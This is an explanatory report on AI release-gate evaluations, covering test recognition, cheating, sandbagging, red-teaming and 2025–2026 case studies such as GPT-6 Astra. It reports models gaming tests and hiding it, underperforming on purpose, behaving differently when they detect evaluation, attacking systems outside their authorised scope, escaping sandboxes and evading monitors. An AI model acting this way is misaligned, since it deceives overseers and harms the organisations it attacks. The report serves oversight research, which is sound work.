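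Testers can also overstate a model's abilities by giving it too much feedback or scoring it too leniently. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's instructions for a chemical synthesis may not find out until the end. Giving the model feedback on every step of a synthesis test would therefore exaggerate the danger and could cause a false hold. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests.

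The experiment used simple techniques and no fine-tuning, so even its highest scores are lower bounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that there is always some way to improve a model's score, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. It says that requiring testers to make more effort than an attacker would is probably too conservative, whereas Campos and colleagues want testers to make at least as much effort as an attacker. For a catastrophic harm the stricter rule seems right, and the slope of the curve makes it more practical. Testers can stop when the curve has flattened, or when going further would cost more than any plausible attacker could spend. Larger tests need better isolation, because agents in one AISI evaluation in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations.

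### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked in its reasoning that a situation looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. A follow-up by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), traced the remarks to a period of RL that trained the model's abilities, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

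These figures come from a single run, but OpenAI reports that newer runs showed similar increases in reasoning about grading and oversight. If Larch followed the same path, it would be within its 10% limit on test recognition at the start of the run and exceed it before the end. Later models mention tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than its predecessors.

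Counting such remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this unstated recognition in the internal activity of six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They built a detector from 16 pairs of prompts, one in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The detector could distinguish test questions from real conversations in every model, with varying accuracy. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 test questions contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained such signs. The researchers had told their AI grader to choose the lower score when in doubt, which probably reduced the number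 of signs it counted somewhat.

Another approach is to ask the model directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 746 records of AI conversations and work sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and telling the two apart perfectly scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which assumes that the model answers honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption.

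The study also shows how much such a measurement depends on its design. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, could lower a score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Every model rated sessions generated by Claude models as less test-like than those from other companies' models. A developer that sets a limit on test recognition therefore also has to keep the questions and comparison data the same, or it could meet the limit just by changing them.

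### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers have run experiments like the one in Anthropic's safety case sketch, steering a model's internal activity to strengthen or suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with a 49-billion-parameter model and a test of whether models favour their own survival. Strengthening recognition cut the measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing it changed almost nothing, which suggests that test recognition had not distorted the original result.

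Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, but a rate of about 8% once researchers partly suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. A decision based only on the first result could have wrongly allowed development to proceed. The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it, and had limited effects elsewhere.

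Anthropic gave two explanations for the Opus result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. Or noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would refuse real attackers for the same reason. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is true. Until somebody finds out, a gate should use the worse of the two results.

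Steering is a limited remedy. According to thezvi, it reduced Opus 4.6's statements about being tested more than it reduced unspoken recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared steering with plain instructions, using a model that outputs a marker when it silently recognizes a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker and worked better than steering. Telling it that it was in deployment did much less, perhaps because a developer can also test a deployed model. A more capable model might not believe either statement.

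Better evidence supports making tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI replayed real conversations with a new model. The model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as it did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. But ordinary conversations rarely contain an opportunity to do serious harm, so testers have to invent scenarios that do, which models are more likely to recognise as tests.

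Recognising a test can also cause false holds. A model might misbehave because it recognises that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences, or because the scenario seems to invite misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tested part of the second idea on GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model. Strengthening internal features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please, increased test recognition about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. This supports a link between pleasing the tester and noticing the test, but it doesn't show how often models fail alignment tests because they are performing for the tester. A developer with a release date would have an incentive to accept that explanation.

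### Cheating

A model can also pass a test in a way the testers didn't intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text while keeping to set rules. AISI counted any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating, whether or not it worked. All five models tried it, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder lists the shares of test runs with an attempt:

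| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Given chance variation alone, the true rate behind 67 in 475 runs could be from 11% to about 17.5%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models may also be due to chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and suggests that the details of training matter more. The rates are lower limits because an AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some.

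AISI also tried two simple ways of detecting cheating, asking models about it afterwards and reading their step-by-step reasoning, but neither was reliable. When asked, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI therefore combines the monitor with manual review of the records behind every capability result it publishes. It isn't aware of any remaining cheating in those results but can't rule it out, and an evaluator may not have time for such reviews before a launch.

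### Three scores for one model

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
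|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure |

Every way of scoring a cheating attempt can lead to a wrong gate decision. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can hide an ability and lead to a false go. Counting it as a success can lead to a false hold if the shortcut exists only in the test. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

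METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be right, but a gate is supposed to catch a model that departs from the trend, and evaluators can't detect such a model by assuming that it follows the trend.

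A better approach is to repair the task and rerun it. After publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its detection of unintended solutions on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. In one version of the test, the new detector flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the problems, and the model still solved eight. Scoring all 11 as failures would have understated the model's ability, though the effect on its overall score was tiny. The same repair would take much longer for tasks that occupy a model for days.

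Cheating is also evidence about alignment, so a developer should record it in the alignment assessment even after correcting the capability score. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This view is reasonable, but it makes a falling rate of cheating hard to interpret. The developer would need some other sign of improvement, such as the monitors still catching staged attempts at the same rate.

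### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, whereas cheating usually makes it look more capable. OpenAI's follow-up study describes a test in which a model answers questions after learning that a score above a certain level will block its deployment. A late checkpoint from o3's RL training underperformed on purpose in 1.7% of samples, and the released model did so in 10.8%. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over the RL run in this test, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. This suggests that the incentive mattered.

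A rate of 10.8% could change a decision. The developer in the earlier example would act if Larch solved at least 15 of 40 hacking exercises. A model that could solve 16 but deliberately failed about one in nine of those would solve about 14 on average, which is below the trigger. The real effect could be smaller, because few capability tests include information about what a high score will lead to, or larger, if the model selectively fails the exercises that matter most.

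Sandbagging leads to false "go" decisions, and it has the weakest countermeasures of any problem discussed here. o3 still underperformed when researchers varied the test in many ways. Penalising reasoning about evaluators during training could again just hide that reasoning. Not telling the model the consequences of a high score removes the stated incentive to underperform, but a model that knows about published safety frameworks could work them out.

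### From early results to the finished model

Every early gate relies on a prediction that a result from today's model will apply to a later one. OpenAI has checked such predictions for nearly finished models by comparing rates of misbehaviour in replayed conversations with the rates after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction of change was correct 84% of the time.

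OpenAI's older method used a fixed set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused failures before. For the types of misbehaviour it covered, it predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. A model that improves on a developer's hardest prompts may therefore be getting worse in ordinary use. The prompts are still useful for checking whether a known attack still works.

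For GPT-5.4, the new method was no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It predicted that calculator hacking, a type of reward hacking, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An underestimate like this could cause a false go. OpenAI traced most of the method's largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI finalized the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results it had set aside, but it had updated the method after the model's release, so this was not quite a true forecast.

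Checkpoints from RL training are a worse guide to the finished model. In a test that pushed the model to falsify records, the late checkpoint of o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and the released version in 0.7%. Sandbagging increased instead, as described above. A bad result at a checkpoint can therefore cause a false hold, and a good result can cause a false go, depending on how later training changes the model. The improvement in the falsification test is also hard to interpret, because the share of samples in which the model reasoned about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing such thoughts down.

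Heidari and colleagues followed two open models, Olmo 7B and 32B, through four stages of training. The internal signal for "this is a test" already existed after pre-training, changed considerably in the first round of fine-tuning, and then stayed almost the same. But the share of the larger model's answers with at least a weak sign of recognizing the test kept rising, from 0.9% after pre-training to 3.4% after the first fine-tuning and 6.1% at the end. A developer who measures recognition before fine-tuning should expect to measure it again afterwards.

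Tests on small models can also underestimate what an attacker gains by removing the safeguards from a large one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models with and without their safeguards in two open-weight families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, and found that the difference in dangerous ability grew with model size. The evidence is limited to these two families, which are older and have weak safeguards. The study estimated danger by multiplying how often a model answered dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones, which could exaggerate the risk if models are worse at the dangerous subjects.

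Ordinary test scores are easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimated a new model's scores from those of older models and a few early results from the new one. For eight models from early 2025, the typical error was 6 to 12 points with one early result and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. One early result is therefore not enough for Larch's developer, whose total allowance for better elicitation was ten points. Ten results could help decide which tests to run first, but half of the individual errors are larger than the typical one, and a gate may depend on a single score.

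METR has had one success with a longer forecast. After testing GPT-5, it predicted that small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, was later consistent with that prediction. The forecast covered only gradual development, so it would not have applied to a model trained in a new way.

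None of these studies tested whether smaller RL runs can predict how a model will behave after a larger one. OpenAI needed that prediction in August 2026, when it used smaller runs to decide whether to start its largest. Testing it would require training a small and a large model by the same method and comparing how they behave. Developers do this whenever they scale up a run, so they could publish the comparisons with little extra work.

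### Whether two red teams find the same faults

If a second red team would find mostly new faults, a clean report from the first means little. No published experiment seems to have given several teams the same frozen model and counted how many faults more than one team found. The available evidence shows only that different testers find different things. VentureBeat, describing the 2024 paper by Ahmad and colleagues, reports that outside specialists found weaknesses that OpenAI's own testing might have missed. The article gives no number, and the specialists may have found these weaknesses because of extra time rather than a different approach.

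People and automated attackers also have different weaknesses. OpenAI said in 2024 that automated methods produce many more attacks, but tend to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that don't work. It tried to correct this by training an attacking model with rewards for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attacks. OpenAI reports that the resulting attacks were more varied and still effective, but this doesn't show whether they included the attacks a human expert would have found.

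A developer could measure the overlap with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 30 faults in Larch, another finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's faults. If its 24 faults are also 40% of all the faults in Larch, the total is 60. The two teams have found 42 different faults, so about 18 remain undiscovered. Teams with similar training and tools will overlap more than this calculation assumes, which makes the estimate too low and a false go more likely. Pairing a human team with an automated one should reduce the problem.

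Two testers may disagree about what the same record shows. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 almost never described certain work tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind the task, but usually did when asked where the task came from. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4 often disagreed with two other models because it gave more weight to how realistic the work was, while they gave more weight to explicit signs of a test. A developer that asks one AI grader one question won't see such disagreements. To find out how much a result depends on the grader, the developer could have a second grader score a sample of the same records and a person settle the conflicts.

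## Gate decisions in practice, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to make gate decisions using tests with these weaknesses. Judging such a decision fairly requires considering what the developer knew and which rule applied at the time, because the outcome is not a reliable measure of how sound the decision was.

### Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone without expert training obtain a biological weapon. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon, some using only the internet and others using a version of the model without its safeguards. The plans written with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high. But someone with a good plan may still be unable to obtain a weapon, and Anthropic could not say whether the model had crossed the company's threshold.

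Under Anthropic's existing policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Its decision on Claude Opus 4 was therefore a conditional go. It released the model on 22 May under its next level of safeguards, with classifiers that block help with biological weapons and tighter protection for the weights. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the older standard.

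On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended its higher security standard to no longer require protecting the model weights against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a critic of safety cases, pointed out that the company had relaxed the requirement just before first having to meet it.

Later evidence suggests that the danger from novices may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those who could use AI models of that period, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic did some unnecessary security work and some biologists had a few requests needlessly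 refused, which is much less harmful than the opposite mistake would have been.

### GPT-6 Astra: holding work while writing the standard

In August 2026, OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about a more dangerous level of capability. Based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

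OpenAI had already slowed down after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It stopped its frontier models from executing code or using internet-connected tools in the research clusters, and let each type of work resume only after checking it. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

In August, OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not meet a new set of security controls and let the others continue. This was less than the full halt to development that its framework requires at the Critical level. The controls included isolated test environments, encryption of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

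This was arguably within the rule, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. But the company was defining the security requirements during the same weeks that it was deciding what met them. Three weeks before it settled the capability question, it had also said publicly that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A developer that has announced it will release a model can still change the date and the conditions, but is unlikely to decide against release.

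OpenAI nonetheless slowed Astra's release. An earlier Axios report, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. No regulator had ordered the delay, and a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to the government.

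OpenAI kept its largest RL run, intended for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer than two weeks while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), gives no results from the runs it used as evidence and no threshold those results had to meet. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the evidence was strong or whether OpenAI had good reason to think it applied to the larger run.

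### Settling the capability question

OpenAI couldn't trust GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench, because some of it may have come from what the model had read in training. In this test, a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control of the program.

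OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. Twenty items are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since a model that solves ten of them could have a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which matters more for a capability threshold because a single confirmed success shows that an ability exists.

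Experts also had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory, without hints. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The outside evidence was more mixed. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

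One way to meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's published account of its expert tests covers two systems, and someone who wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could have argued that two is not "many". OpenAI took the cautious reading and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. It took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to this finding, and OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra in the meantime. This is a good way to handle an inconclusive capability result.

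### The conditions on Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits on its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities. The standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to write a demonstration attack for a known weakness, compared with 92% under the settings for vetted defenders, which OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on who gets those settings. OpenAI has a commercial reason to widen the group, since it sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

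Before the release, OpenAI tested Astra's refusals against a fixed set of hacking-related jailbreaks, with the other safeguards switched off. Astra refused 91.5% (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). OpenAI's intervals imply a test of roughly 350 prompts, so about 30 attacks still worked on Astra.

The gap between the models probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Attacks designed against Astra would test it harder. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned that attacker's patterns.

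OpenAI also tested the model together with its classifiers. Four outside red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. If each organisation counts as one independent trial, as in the earlier example of ten expert teams, four failed attempts are compatible with a 53% chance that a fifth, equally skilled organisation would succeed. But OpenAI's own automated search, which used at least 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, found new jailbreaks that helped with writing attacks. OpenAI fixed these and says it is still testing the fixes.

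Developers usually have to make release-gate decisions using evidence of this quality. That makes the limited access more important, because a jailbreak of the standard version can expose abilities that OpenAI meant to reserve for vetted users.

### What the zero in the decoy test supports

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed an alignment test using some of the hardest hacking exercises from a public set called ExploitGym. It planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on these decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 55.4% of runs according to the system card, and in 56% of attempts according to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier.

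OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the assigned problem honestly in 0.3% of runs. If that was one run, there were between 286 and 400 in total. With no attacks in that many runs, the 95% upper limit on Astra's attack rate would be between 0.7% and 1%. The table compares this with launch tests that have published counts. The ranges assume that runs are independent.

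| Test and tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% range for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on decoys (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0, in perhaps 286 to 400 runs | up to about 1% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed staff tasks (OpenAI) | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 | 0.04% to 0.09% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Attacks outside the permitted targets, internet not mentioned in the rules (AISI) | not given | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |
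| The same, with internet use more clearly forbidden (AISI) | not given | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

A difference of 55 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so Astra attacked such decoys much less often than its predecessor. Astra's zero observed attacks don't rule out a low attack rate, though. At a rate of 1%, a thousand agents working on such problems would still produce about ten attacks.

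The true limit is probably higher because OpenAI used a small selection of problems and only two kinds of decoy. If 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 problems, with a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same problem, they would be equivalent to about 81 independent runs, and the limit would rise to 3.6%. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

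The replayed staff tasks are better evidence about ordinary work because there are so many of them. Astra received half as many serious flags as Sol, for actions such as taking a password from a running service to read private messages. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the model's step-by-step reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is shorter and contains less incriminating information. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. The decoy test avoids this problem because it counts attacks regardless of what the model writes.

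### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra knowing that its monitors would work less well on the model. In one test of whether a model can shape its own reasoning on request, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. When researchers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

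This weakens other parts of the assessment. OpenAI found that Astra was below its Critical threshold in biology and its High threshold in self-improvement, both on the basis of low test scores. Those scores are informative only if Astra was trying, which OpenAI can't confirm if it can't detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra underperformed deliberately on these tests, and Astra hid its sandbagging only when researchers explicitly told it to evade detection. But in a different test, Astra wrote down less of its reasoning after merely learning about a monitor.

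OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break restrictions. For a large public release, the company relies mainly on alignment and treats monitoring as a second layer. This argument is weaker because the alignment evidence depends partly on the same reasoning. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

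No public pass mark governed this trade-off. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but does not say what the limit is. It also introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, but did not publish the score a model needs. Its public case for release was largely that Astra behaved better than Sol. This is a weak criterion for a much more capable model, because less frequent misbehavior can still do more harm overall. If Astra misbehaves half as often but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by half.

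### An outside test with the opposite ranking

AISI's test also began with a difficult hacking exercise, but here the model's earlier attempts had failed and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so no attack could reach a real system. In some runs, Astra invented identities, made useful contributions to an open-source project to gain its developers' trust, and then tried to slip in malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they already use.

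In the launch results in the table, Astra behaved this way in 12% of runs when the rules did not mention the internet and in 0.4% when they more clearly excluded it. A developer could lower the risk by writing clearer rules, but some users will not write rules that clear.

According to The Next Web, AISI published a comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 28 September. A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra's rise from 12% does not necessarily mean it had become worse, because AISI was still running follow-up experiments and small changes to this test can move the rate a great deal. The ranking of the two models is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's decoy test, in which Sol looked far more dangerous.

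One possible explanation is that the later result counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Sol may have attempted attacks more than 6.3% of the time but sometimes failed. Another is that OpenAI's training may have taught Astra to avoid infrastructure close to its assigned task without teaching it the more general rule about authorised targets. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to imitate the decoy test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere.

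Astra also often considered whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes noticed real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave in deployment. But this explanation is only partly reassuring, because AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting against real targets.

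The launch documents included AISI's finding of 60 attacks in 499 runs, so OpenAI knew about the behaviour when it released Astra. The later comparison undermines the more general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. AISI's test left out the classifiers and monitoring, which also affect whether the release was a false go.

### The September pause

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused work on its most capable models. Its August procedures required teams to stop the activity that triggered a serious alert, but no published rule required a halt across all its frontier training. OpenAI deserves credit for going further than its written rules, but it therefore had no rule for deciding when to end the pause.

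The incident is evidence against the August decision. OpenAI had made network isolation a condition for restarting, and a configuration error was enough to bypass it. This suggests that nobody had tested the rebuilt environment hard enough. It doesn't make the whole restart a mistake, because monitoring and response are supposed to limit the damage when isolation fails.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)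 reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Users who had installed every official update would still have been exposed.

OpenAI repaired the faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It explained the decision publicly on 23 October. The part of the explanation closest to a criterion is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. This standard would allow routes that take effort to exploit and routes that the monitors can detect. It may be reasonable if the monitors are good and somebody responds quickly. But an explanation published three weeks after the restart can't show that OpenAI chose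 the standard before seeing the results.

The two news reports also don't mention a round of attacks after the last repair that found no faults. The first round was useful because it found so many faults, but a search that finds many faults in a few days has probably missed some. Like any repaired system, the environment needed a retest, preferably by a different team.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a separate pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

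If an agent can hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, a sandbox that is difficult but possible to escape is much less acceptable. The reviewers could check the repair by repeating their original attack, which should take far less work than finding it did. Until they do, OpenAI's statement is the only public evidence that the flaw is fixed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had also planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The release gate led to a hold, or perhaps a no-go, because of how the model tended to behave. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework describe what a model can do, so none obviously applied to this result.

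The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a commercial product at OpenAI even when its release is close. Without figures, it is harder to judge how strict the decision was. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it also left its authorised scope in some tests. The successor may have been clearly worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the September incident, in which case GPT-6 Astra might have failed the new standard too. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

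A hold also produces little evidence about whether it was right. If OpenAI had released the model and it had caused harm, outsiders might have learned that the decision to proceed was wrong. While the model stays on the company's servers, they can hardly tell whether it is safe or dangerous.

### What outsiders can infer from selected evidence

OpenAI publishes a great deal by industry standards, including unfavorable results, but it chooses what to publish and when. Its announcement of 1 September illustrated Astra's alignment with charts of two tests in which Astra had no failures. The system card, published two days later, added a third test from the same group, which checks whether a model respects a barrier such as an access-denied message. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs. This was much lower than Sol's 64%, but someone who had read only the announcement would have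 had no reason to expect it.

Even accurate results mislead when readers don't know how many tests were run. If a flawed model has a 30% chance of a clean result on each of ten independent tests, there is an 85% chance that at least two come out clean, so two clean results would be weak evidence of safety. A developer can remove this doubt by publishing its list of planned tests before running them and then reporting every result.

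The argument for releasing Astra is also mostly private. The system card only summarises the internal Safeguards Report that informed the decision. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the pass marks, when OpenAI set them, or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

Withholding some evidence does less damage if a trusted outsider can say how much it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it explicitly notes. Readers still can't see the missing material, but unlike with a developer's own summary, they know that an outsider saw it and would have reached the same view.

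The known decisions are a biased sample. A company gains some credit for announcing a pause, and an incident that affects outsiders is hard to keep secret. But when a company proceeds with a model that failed an internal test, outsiders don't hear about it unless an employee speaks up or an investigator finds the records. These cases show that gates sometimes hold for weeks at a time, but not how often.

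## Failures that passed the gates or arose during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had misbehaved when staff used it, in ways its tests had missed. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

### A model that worked longer than its tests

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, and it then failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

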